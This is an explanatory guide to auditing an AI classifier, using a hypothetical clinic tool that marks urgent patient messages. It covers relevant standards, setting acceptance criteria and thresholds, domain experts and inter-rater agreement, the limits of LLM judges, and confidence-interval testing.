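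An auditor can use the 5259 series to judge the data used to build and test a system. For the invented tool, the auditor would ask whether the old messages come from the same mix of patients as the new ones, and whether their labels are correct. The 24029 series deals with robustness, or how well a neural network performs when its inputs change. The auditor would still have to decide which changes, such as slang or spelling mistakes, matter to this clinic.

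The tool is a classifier, so ISO/IEC 4213 would be the obvious source of performance measures. Another draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the evaluation of systems that process language, including how to choose a method and interpret its results.

Two proposals in ETUC's February bulletin would suit the clinic even better. ISO/IEC TS 26312 would help health organisations find and treat bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems. ISO/IEC 26582 would set requirements for assessing whether a particular AI system is functionally correct, which a 42001 certificate does not cover. But members were still voting on whether to start work on either proposal.

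The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions. An organisation governs its AI work by assigning responsibility, maps the context and possible harms, measures the risks, and manages them by deciding what to do. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. In 2024, NIST added a free profile for generative AI, which produces text or images.

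Kim and colleagues classify both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations mainly use internally. A supplier's statement that it "follows NIST" is therefore not a test result, and an auditor should ask to see the list of risks, the measurements and the decisions the process produced.

### The European standards and the presumption of conformity

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a set of standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once they publish one, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.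 Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it complies.

The presumption covers only what the standard covers. The European Commission's request applies this limit to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gets no presumption about accuracy. JRC points out that documents containing only guidance and recommendations can't give a presumption at all.

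Only one of the main standards, EN 18286, is finished. It sets requirements for the quality management system that providers must have under Article 17 of the Act. The draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

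EN 18286 gives providers a clearer route through Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." The standard covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its work, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't show whether a product works.

In July 2026, drafts on these subjects were still in development:

- risk management (prEN 18228)
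- logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229, in three parts)
- cybersecurity (prEN 18282)
- bias (prEN 18283)
- the quality of datasets (prEN 18284)
- conformity assessment (prEN 18285)

A standard on accuracy is harder to find. In February, ETUC described a part of prEN 18229 on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité listed three parts of prEN 18229, all on other subjects, and the only major European draft with accuracy in its title was about computer vision. The work may have moved to a document not on that list. Either way, the invented clinic's auditor has no finished European standard on accuracy to use.

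The timetable is tight. iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, providers would get a presumption of conformity for logging around the end of August 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties apply. In the amendment that postponed those duties, published on EUR-Lex, EU lawmakers had already cited the delay to standards.

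In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on an AI standard if its public consultation goes well. When they skip the vote, they leave comments from the consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Auditors can therefore expect some of these standards to have a second edition soon after the first.

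Private bodies are writing standards with legal force, and a non-governmental organisation complained that the European Commission had not done enough to keep the process open and accountable. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

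### A private scheme for AI agents

Private companies write standards too. The company AIUC, for example, created AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Desai reports that AIUC now offers it jointly with AICPA, the American accountants' association. The customer gets an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy.

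The combination makes sense because it covers both the organisation and its product. The scheme includes technical tests of the agents, which testers repeat every quarter. An agent could still change the day after a test and run for almost three months before the next one. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, calls the offering promising.

Following AIUC-1 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. A buyer should ask which tests were run on the agent, what the pass marks were and who set them. The invented clinic has little use for the scheme now because its tool only marks messages. If the company later let the tool reply to patients or book appointments, a standard for agents would be much more relevant.

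### From a quality word to an acceptance criterion

The nurses at the invented clinic want the tool to be "reliable", but nobody can test that yet. The ISO model defines reliability as performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period, and nobody has specified the functions, conditions or period. The nurses probably also mean functional correctness, since their main worry is that the tool will miss a sick patient.

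To turn the word into an acceptance criterion, the clinic has to settle the attribute, the harm to guard against, the measure, the population, the threshold, the required certainty and who approves the criterion. The harm is the easiest place to start. When the auditor asks the nurses what an unreliable tool would do, they describe two failures, and each needs its own criterion.

| Part | Missed messages | False alarms |
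|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Correctness on urgent messages | Correctness on all other messages |
| Harm | A patient who needs help today waits too long | Needless marks delay the nurse in reaching urgent messages |
| Measure | Share of urgent messages that the tool marks (its sensitivity) | Share of other messages that the tool marks |
| Population | Urgent messages from this clinic's patients | All other messages from this clinic's patients |
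| Threshold | At least 95% | At most 8% |
| Required certainty | The lower end of a 95% confidence interval must be at least 95% | The measured share must be within the limit |
| Approved by | The clinic's medical director | The clinic's medical director |

The tool must catch at least 95% of urgent messages, judged by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, and flag at most 8% of the others.

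Without the limit on false alarms, a tool could pass by marking every message.

The population matters because a supplier can easily quote a good result from a different one. The invented company might have tested its tool on messages from a large hospital, where patients write about different problems. A separate criterion for patients who write in a second language would be tested only on messages from those patients.

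The required certainty deals with luck. If the tool catches exactly 95% of the urgent messages in a test, its true rate could well be lower, because the test used only a sample. A confidence interval is a range that shows how far the true rate may lie from the measured one. By requiring the lower end to reach 95%, the clinic makes the company show that the tool is probably good enough even if the test flattered it. A tool that scores exactly 95% will therefore fail. (The two figures of 95% have nothing to do with each other. The clinic could have asked for 90% of urgent messages and kept the same kind of interval.)

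The clinic can be less cautious about false alarms. It has 49 ordinary messages for every urgent one, so it can measure the false alarm rate precisely. Going slightly over the limit would also waste some time but is less likely to hurt anyone.

The person who approves the criteria should have the power to refuse the tool and should answer for the harm if it fails, which rules out the company's sales manager. Before signing, the medical director should see the percentages as monthly numbers. A tool that only just met both thresholds would catch 190 of the 200 urgent messages and miss 10. It would also mark 784 of the 9,800 other messages as urgent. Only about one in five of its 974 marks would be on an urgent message, because non-urgent messages far outnumber urgent ones.

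These criteria cover correctness, but ISO's definition of reliability also includes conditions and a period of time. The clinic could state that the criteria apply to one version of the tool, during normal opening hours, until the company changes the tool or its underlying language model. It could then decide which other qualities on the list need a pass mark. Some will need only a yes or no, such as whether a nurse can remove a mark.

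### Where the thresholds come from

The law seldom provides a number. No law states, for example, what share of urgent messages the invented tool must catch. One exception is the 0.8 level for impact ratios in American hiring, but that is a warning level, not a pass mark. Any minimum a law does set is only a starting point, because a system can meet it and still perform badly.

Current human performance is often a better guide. The clinic can go through its old messages and count how many urgent ones got a late reply. To be cautious, it can assume that every urgent message the tool misses will get a late reply. At the 95% threshold, that means 10 late replies a month. If more than 10 urgent messages a month get a late reply now, the tool should be an improvement, provided the nurse reads the marked messages the same day. If fewer than 10 do, the threshold is too low or the clinic doesn't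 need the tool.

An equal error rate wouldn't make a tool and a person equally safe, though. People's mistakes tend to be scattered, since a tired nurse may miss one sort of message today and another tomorrow. A tool may miss the same sort every time, so that one group of patients suffers nearly all the errors.

The third source is the cost of errors. Most classifiers have a setting that controls how readily they mark a message. Making the tool more sensitive catches more urgent messages but also causes more false alarms, and the change is worthwhile if:

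extra urgent messages caught × harm of missing one > extra false alarms × cost of each

For example, going from 95% to 98% would catch six more urgent messages a month. If it also caused 300 more false alarms, the clinic would be accepting 50 false alarms for each extra urgent message caught. The clinic might well find that worthwhile if the extra message came from someone with chest pain.

The clinic can base the limit on false alarms on how long the nurse needs to read the marked messages. At a limit of 8%, the 974 marked messages a month come to about 32 a day, which take a little over an hour to read at two minutes each. At 20%, there would be up to 72 a day, and the last urgent patient could wait almost two and a half hours. The clinic might reasonably choose 8% so that the nurse finishes the marked messages early in the day.

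The clinic still has to judge how bad a missed message is, but the arithmetic shows where that judgement enters, and the clinic should write its reasons next to the number. If the nurses later find that a marked message takes five minutes rather than two, they will know which threshold to reconsider. Another reason for the company not to choose the threshold is that it may lose a sale if the threshold is strict, while a lax one may harm a patient's health.

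### Why most standards have no numbers

An auditor may buy several standards and find no pass marks in them. Kim and colleagues criticize AI evaluation more generally, saying that many approaches are too abstract to put into practice and lack concrete standards for judging a system. If a standard only requires a company to choose suitable measures and thresholds, a careless company can choose easy ones and still say that it followed the standard.

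According to JRC, the main reason for leaving accuracy measures and thresholds out of the European standards is that the same standards have to work for many kinds of system in many sectors, and it may not be possible to prescribe numbers for every one. JRC's researchers therefore want the standards to set rules for choosing the measures and thresholds. A provider would have to show, with documented evidence, that its choices are appropriate for the risks. Standards for particular types of system, such as those that process language, could then add more detail.

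The invented clinic shows why this is sensible. Catching 95% of urgent messages is acceptable there only because a nurse still reads every message. If the tool deleted the messages it didn't mark, 95% would be far too low. A standard that set a 95% pass mark for all message-sorting tools would be too strict for some and dangerously lenient for others.

But this argument against one number for everything doesn't rule out a minimum in a standard for a single, well-understood use. A company could also still choose its threshold after seeing the results. A general standard could prevent that without setting any numbers, by requiring providers to fix their thresholds before testing and publish their reasons. Until there is such a standard, the clinic can put the same requirement in its contract.

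## What domain experts do

Domain experts have professional knowledge of the field in which people will use the system. In an audit, they name harms, help to set thresholds, choose test cases, supply reference answers, probe for failures and judge which errors matter. For example, the invented clinic's medical director can't choose a pass mark for missed messages without knowing what happens to patients who wait too long for a reply. An auditor who specialises in AI is unlikely to know this, so the clinic needs a domain expert.

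Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot shows how testers use such experts on real products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that build or use generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) concludes that human experts are critical at every stage of testing.

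Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, so the pilot mostly tested systems after deployment. The organisers didn't ask for the test results. The pilot is good evidence of what testers asked experts to do, but it can't show how much the experts improved the tests. A successor, described in OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), began in July 2025 and is ongoing.

### Harms, thresholds and test cases

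An engineer could guess that the hypothetical clinic's tool might miss a message about chest pain. A nurse would also think of a patient who asks for a repeat prescription and mentions in passing that their insulin ran out yesterday. In the Singapore pilot, the company Fourtitude worried that its customer-service chatbot might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. A general list of AI risks would include offensive content, but only someone who knows Malaysia well would know what people there find offensive.

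Practitioners also have to say how serious each harm is, because the threshold depends on it. A layperson can do the arithmetic afterwards. Before anyone agrees to a threshold, an expert should check what the score measures. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a score for summaries that treats all the key facts in a document as equally important. In a colonoscopy report, the number of polyps may matter so much that a summary that gets it wrong is useless. Another common measure, "faithfulness", has two versions: one checks that the source supports every statement in the output, and the other checks only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary that invented a symptom could fail the first and pass the second.

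IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on the pilot, tells organisations to set thresholds before testing but lets them change the thresholds afterwards with justification. They might tighten a threshold if the harms turn out worse than expected, or relax it if they have added another safeguard. The expert who helped set the threshold should have to approve any change.

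Good test cases are hard to produce. Thirteen of the 17 pilot participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) describes problems with test cases produced by software. The study tested whether four AI models would notice that a medical question lacked important information. A program removed the information by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Afrasyab, a physician, then reviewed 33 of the shortened conversations. In 14 of them the question was still answerable, and another 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks that did not call for medical caution. A layperson might have spotted the administrative tasks, but recognizing which questions a model could still answer safely took medical knowledge.

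IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is high. Practitioners don't have to write them all. For Changi Airport's chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport's business staff to develop profiles of typical users, then used a language model to generate many questions those users might ask. Similarly, a nurse at the invented clinic could choose real messages that cover the important kinds of urgency, and a trained layperson could add spelling mistakes and slang. The nurse would still have to check a sample, because a small change in wording can change how urgent a message is.

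### Reference answers

A reference answer is the answer testers treat as correct when they score a system. For the invented tool, it is a nurse's judgement on whether a message needs a same-day reply. A trained layperson could record what language a message is in or whether it mentions a medicine, but shouldn't decide whether the reply can wait until tomorrow.

Old records don't always contain usable reference answers. Changi General Hospital had historical reports to test its summariser on, but experts still had to annotate them. The testing firm, SoftServe, then compared the facts the application extracted with those in the experts' version, and used a decision tree based on medical guidelines to check the recommendation that followed from those facts. Ordinary scripts could run both checks, so the experts didn't have to read every output.

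Reference answers are harder to write when a system produces free text, because many different answers may be good. HealthBench, a large test from OpenAI and the source of Afrasyab's conversations, uses expert-written criteria instead. A language model checks each answer against the criteria, which lets testers apply the experts' judgement to any number of answers. The four models in Afrasyab's study met 91% to 98% of the criteria, weighted by importance, on the original conversations. On the shortened ones, one automated judge found that the models gave overconfident answers 6% to 28% of the time. Different judges graded the two tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can score high on expert-written criteria and still fail in a way the test doesn't cover.

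Some researchers prefer to show experts two answers and ask which is better, because writing fixed criteria requires already knowing what makes an answer good. Such comparisons work well for choosing between products, but the better of two answers may still be dangerous, and an auditor usually has to decide whether one product is good enough.

### Probing, and deciding which errors matter

Prepared test cases cover only the failures that someone expected, so testers also probe the system, changing their questions in response to what it does. This is often called red teaming. IMDA distinguishes domain experts, who understand the subtleties of a harm, from AI experts, who know the tricks that break a model's safeguards, and end users, who know how people will use the system. It prefers technically skilled testers to lay users for deliberate attacks, and recommends domain experts for a specific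 professional risk and a mixture for an open-ended search.

In late 2024 IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies, probe language models for cultural bias. The experts first listed the forms that stereotypes take in their own countries, then tested the models in their own languages. They found bias, most often about gender, in everyday use as well as in attacks. A team working only in English would have missed much of this.

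To test the invented tool, a nurse might bury a dangerous symptom in a long complaint about parking. Patients could write as they normally do, which a nurse would find hard to imitate. Testers of other systems may have to read violent or abusive material, so IMDA also advises limiting their exposure and supporting them.

After the tests, a trained layperson can sort the invented tool's missed messages into groups, such as very short messages or messages in a second language, but a nurse has to judge which patients would have come to harm. Two tools could each miss ten messages, but one might miss sore throats while the other misses signs of sepsis. As with the pass marks, the nurse should write down what counts as a serious error before seeing any results.

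### Choosing experts, and how many

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists expertise among its criteria for choosing who designs a test. Even a simple set of questions, it points out, can require deep knowledge of a subject such as virology. The paper also notes that much of the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models belongs to AI companies, or to firms that depend on those companies for work. Most ordinary audits don't have this problem. If the tool is made for nurses, for example, thousands of nurses have no connection with the company that made it.

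Experts need to know the specific subject they are judging, not just hold a professional title, since medicine and law are too broad for anyone to know all of either. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) matched questions to physicians by specialty, so that cardiologists judged answers about cardiology. The study compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for physicians, with three general-purpose models. 149 American physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to 620 real questions. They covered 30 specialties, with about five physicians in each, and Feng and colleagues warn that this is too few to estimate performance within any one specialty.

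The number of experts needed depends on the task. A few people with different jobs may be enough to list harms. For reference answers, at least two experts should rate the same cases, because auditors can't measure disagreement with only one. The experts should work separately and without seeing the system's output, which might influence them. In the invented clinic, two nurses could each rate the same 200 old messages, and a doctor could settle their disagreements.

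At two minutes a message, each nurse would need almost seven hours. AI Verify Foundation found that people widely accept the need for experts but underestimate how much work the experts must do. For comparison, in many of the pilot's cases, testing took 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks.

### Cohen's kappa

The invented clinic's auditor gives the nurses a sample with far more urgent messages than usual. In an ordinary batch of 200, only about four would be urgent, too few to show whether the nurses agree about them. The nurses rate the messages as follows:

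| | Nurse B: urgent | Nurse B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: urgent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Nurse A: not urgent | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 messages, or 90%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both nurses call most messages not urgent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

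Each nurse calls 20% of the messages urgent. If they chose messages at random at that rate, they would both say "urgent" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of messages and both say "not urgent" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

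Kappa can fall sharply when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the nurses had both said "urgent" for 2 messages and "not urgent" for 178, and each nurse alone had again called 10 of the remaining 20 urgent. They would still agree on 90% of the messages, but chance agreement would rise to about 89% and kappa would drop to 0.11. The low kappa is justified here, since they agreed on only 2 of the 22 messages that either nurse considered urgent. But because kappa depends on how common each answer is, nobody should compare kappas from samples with very different mixtures of answers. An auditor should publish the whole table along with the kappa.

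Published descriptions of kappa are inconsistent too, so it is better to ask for the number. Feng and colleagues call values of 0.23 to 0.38 "moderate to high", whereas *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) calls values between 0.2 and 0.4 only "fair". *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of AI-written court judgments, calls 0.452 "substantial".

Real experts often agree less than the nurses in the invented example. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians judged whether each of 50 AI answers had handled missing information properly. They agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47. One approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians' ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of each other only about three-quarters of the time.

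### What disagreement does to a score

If the invented tool copied nurse A's judgement perfectly, it would catch only 30 of the 40 messages that nurse B marked urgent. Both the tool and nurse A would then score 75% and fail the clinic's 95% criterion. A tool can't be expected to match one expert more closely than a competent colleague does, and if it did, it might only have learned that expert's habits.

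The auditor has to decide how to treat the 20 disputed messages. Suppose the tool marks all 30 messages that both nurses called urgent, and 5 of the disputed ones:

| Which messages count as urgent | Number | Caught by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that both nurses called urgent | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Those plus the disputed ones that a doctor calls urgent (say 10) | 40 | 34 | 85% |
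| Those that either nurse called urgent | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The tool is the same in every row. (A real test would also need many more urgent messages to show that the tool met the criterion.) Since the rule can determine the verdict, it should be written down with the acceptance criteria before testing starts.

The clinic should also find out why the nurses disagreed. They may have had different ideas about a message that arrives just before closing time. If so, the clinic can clarify its definition and ask them to rate a new batch. Shahul E.S., co-founder of the testing firm Ragas, advises reviewers to record a reason with every judgement, which makes such misunderstandings easier to find. Other disagreements will remain because the nurses differ about how much risk is acceptable. Hiding those behind a single "correct" answer would be misleading, so the auditor can report the score with and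 without the disputed messages.

A majority vote doesn't always resolve disagreement between raters. Afrasyab added his own ratings to those of two independent clinicians and agreed with the stricter one on 47 of the 50 answers, so the majority verdict was close to his own view. He disclosed this and treated the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence.

### Can a language model replace the expert?

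Experts are expensive, and a system that writes free text may need thousands of answers checked after every update. Many testers therefore have another language model grade the answers against set criteria. In the Singapore pilot, 13 or 14 of the 17 tests used automated judges, and about as many used human reviewers. The accounting firm PwC, which took part as a tester and has developed automated judging tools, wrote that getting statistically meaningful results from human assessment is "nearly impossible and impractical". This overstates the difficulty, since the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study typically took about two minutes per comparison, although the organisers had to email 12,000 physicians to find 149 who would finish.

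Automated judges do best on tasks that require little interpretation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 82% to 93% on structured tasks such as extracting facts from documents, but 64% to 79% on summaries and reports. For complex reasoning, the judges agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other.

An AI judge's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on which expert judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported agreement rates, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

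An automated judge's errors may also all go in the same direction. Afrasyab compared four judges with two independent clinicians, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Of the 50 answers, GPT-5.5 approved 17 that this clinician rejected, and rejected only one that the clinician approved. The judges' ratings were closer to those of the more lenient clinician, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that clinician. Fifty answers and two clinicians are too few to establish how lenient judges are in general. But consistent leniency is dangerous in a safety audit, because testing more answers won't cancel it out.

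AI judges may also favour their own answers. When GPT-5.5 graded its own answers in that study, it marked 14% as overconfident, while the three judges from other companies put the figure at 30%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar preference when they gave three models the same comparisons as their physicians. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. On a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, agreement with the physicians averaged −0.20 for GPT-5.5, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

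Results in law are also mixed. In *AppellateGen*, four legal experts checked an AI judge on 50 cases. Its scores matched theirs fairly well on logical reasoning (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on factual consistency (0.45). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* compared several models with one expert on 30 human-rights documents. Agreement was fair at best, and the sample was too small to make even that result reliable. *BenGER* (2026), which covers German law, found that its AI judge's average grades were very close to those of human reviewers. A formal test then compared the judge with a single expert to see whether it could stand in for a human. It passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI. An auditor who validates a judge on human-written answers might therefore trust it too much on AI-written ones.

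The evidence conflicts on whether using several judges helps. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. But when Feng and colleagues combined their three judges, the correlation with the physicians was −0.07. In Afrasyab's study, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four judges had approved.

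On this evidence, automated judges are good enough to check extracted facts against a source and to repeat a large test after a small update, if experts have graded a sample of the same kind of output and found few serious mistakes. They can also make a first selection of answers for experts to read. They aren't yet good enough to decide alone whether medical or legal advice is safe, or to rank systems of similar quality. Newer models may do better, but auditors still have to check the judge they plan to use, which should preferably come from a different developer than the system under test. IMDA also says that automated judges should supplement expert judgement rather than replace it, especially when the stakes are high.

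The invented clinic's tool either marks a message or doesn't, so a simple script can compare its marks with the nurses' answers, and the clinic doesn't need an automated judge. If a language model wrote the reference answers to save the nurses' time, the test would measure only how well two models agree, and both might miss the patient without insulin.

### Users and affected people

Professionals know a lot about the people they serve, but they don't live with the results as those people do. A nurse can say which messages are urgent, while a patient can say they stopped writing to the clinic after waiting three days for a reply, or that they always play down their symptoms to avoid being a nuisance. The receptionist may know that patients who get no answer by noon start telephoning. Auditors should treat what patients and receptionists tell them as a separate source of evidence, not as a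 less technical version of the expert's opinion.

Auditors can invite such people and still learn little. In the trial of the third-party assurance framework on a housing-allocation tool, some interviewees, especially those without a technical background, struggled with the auditors' questions. Kim and colleagues quote one end-user who found the framework so far from their usual way of thinking that they said, "I don't know if I was helpful". This person, who had worked directly with people in need of housing, also doubted that those people would understand the questions at all, but the trial did not test this.

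Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors need training in rephrasing questions for different people, and suggest asking people less about stages of development they don't know well. A patient at the invented clinic can't say much about "problem formulation", but can explain what they did the last time they needed a quick answer. The auditor could also show patients a few sample messages and ask what they would expect to happen next. For a system already in a trial, AI Verify Foundation suggests observing where users ignore or overrule its output, which requires no technical vocabulary.

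Patients may hesitate to criticise a clinic that treats them, so someone from outside the clinic should interview them. One patient representative can't speak for everyone, so if the clinic is worried about people who write in a second language, it has to talk to some of them, with an interpreter if necessary.

### How expert input goes wrong

Sometimes people consult the experts too late, as the firm behind the abandoned document-tagging tool did with its intended users. A nurse who first sees the invented tool a week before launch can still find errors, but will struggle to persuade anyone that the clinic needed more staff instead.

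Experts from one profession may also overlook what others need. If only doctors set the criteria for the invented tool, they might accept more false alarms than the nurse can handle. Even well-matched specialists have this limitation. Feng and colleagues think that matching physicians to questions by specialty improves judgements of accuracy but may worsen judgements of clinical usefulness. Benbouzid and colleagues note that an audit team often needs people from several disciplines. The experts it consults often need to come from several disciplines too.

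The company being audited may choose the experts. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence ran the survey that recruited the physicians, 52% of the participants had accounts with it, and its product came first. The researchers were more careful than most auditors. Among other precautions, they hid which system had written each answer, gave only an independent statistician access to the data, and analysed users and non-users separately. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among non-users, which suggests that familiarity explains some of the lead, but not all of it. In the invented clinic, the auditor should choose the nurses, include some who have never worked with the company, and state in the report how they were found and who paid them.

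## Testing whether the system is reliable enough

Once the invented clinic has its acceptance criteria and its nurses have supplied reference answers, the auditor can easily count how many urgent messages the tool misses. Predicting how the tool will perform on new messages is harder, and depends largely on decisions the auditor makes before the test.

### Fixing the plan

The auditor should write down the version, the data and the criteria before running anything. A version number alone isn't enough, because the invented tool's marks depend on the company's code, its instructions to the language model, the setting for how readily the tool marks a message, and the model itself, which another developer may update without warning. The auditor can record all of these and rerun a few messages at the end of the test to check that the marks haven't changed.

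The test data should resemble the messages the tool will receive. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are published sets of test tasks with a way of scoring them. About one in eight relied only on data that was easy to get. One example in the paper is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it tested the tool only on messages from July, because none would come from flu season.

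Urgent messages are also rare. To find 300 by reading the inbox from the beginning, nurses would have to judge about 15,000 messages, which would take 500 hours at two minutes each. Starting with the messages that staff treated as urgent at the time would be quicker, but it would leave out the urgent ones that staff overlooked, where the tool could help most. Nurses should therefore also reread a random sample of the messages that staff treated as ordinary. Nobody should use the tool's own marks to select messages, because the test would then leave out the urgent ones the tool missed.

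A test set with extra urgent messages can also overstate how often the tool is right when it marks a message as urgent. Suppose the set contains 300 urgent and 300 ordinary messages, and the tool marks 96% of the urgent ones and 8% of the ordinary ones. About 92% of its marks would be correct. In the clinic's real inbox, where urgent messages are rarer, only about 20% would be.

The contract should already prevent the company from getting the test messages. Bean and colleagues warn that models can learn published test items even when their developers act in good faith. Models scored significantly lower on new questions resembling GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, probably because the originals were in their training data.

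A tool that fails needs fresh messages for its retest, and each retest is another chance to pass by luck. A tool that really catches 95% of urgent messages, the clinic's threshold, has less than a 2% chance of passing one test of 300. Over 20 fresh tests, it has more than a 25% chance of passing at least once. The auditor should therefore report every attempt.

### Twelve missed messages

Suppose the auditor tests the invented tool on 300 urgent messages and it misses 12. Its sensitivity is 288 ÷ 300, or 96%. That is above the 95% threshold, but the clinic requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 95%.

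The Wilson method, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* explains in its statistics handbook, calculates the interval as follows:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of urgent messages, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 300, the interval is 95.4% ± 2.3 percentage points, or 93.1% to 97.7%, so the tool doesn't meet the criterion.

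The 95% confidence level means that if the auditor repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true sensitivity. This result shows only that the company hasn't yet demonstrated that the sensitivity is high enough, not that it is below 95%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). It tends to make good systems look more reliable than the test justifies. If a tool catches every message in a small test, the part after the ± is zero, as if the tool were certain to be perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of text classifiers and found that the Wald interval was among the least accurate methods, while the Wilson interval did better. In some simulations, the Wald interval contained the true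 rate far less than 95% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson intervals for small tests of language models, or Bayesian ones, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the rate.

The same 96% would pass with about 2,000 urgent messages, or ten months of the clinic's traffic. The interval would then run from just over 95% to 96.8%. Rearranging the Wilson formula gives the smallest test that can meet a threshold T:

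n = z² × T(1 − T) ÷ (p − T)²

For a threshold of 95%, this gives the following sizes:

| Measured sensitivity | Urgent messages needed | Months of the clinic's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | about 1,825 | 9 |
| 97% | about 460 | 2.3 |
| 98% | about 205 | 1 |
| 99% | about 115 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 73 | 0.4 |

A tool that is only slightly better than the threshold needs a very large test to show it, while a much better tool can pass with a smaller test. In the test of 300 messages, the tool could have missed up to seven and still passed.

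These sample sizes assume a particular measured result, but the measured result also depends on chance. A tool with a true sensitivity of 96% would pass a test of 2,000 messages only about half the time. One with a true sensitivity of 98% would pass a test of 300 messages about three-quarters of the time, and a test of 600 almost always. The company should do this calculation before the audit, since it may find that improving the tool costs less than collecting ten months of messages.

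Assume that the invented tool stays within its 8% limit on false alarms.

### Patients who write in a second language

Of the 300 urgent messages, 40 came from people writing in a second language, and the tool missed 5 of these. Its sensitivity for this group was 87.5%, with an interval from 73.9% to 94.5%. It missed 7 of the 260 messages from everyone else, a sensitivity of 97.3%.

The whole interval for the second-language group is below 95%, which is strong evidence of a problem. The Wald formula would instead give an interval from 77.3% to 97.7%, which a company could use to argue that the true rate might well be above 95%.

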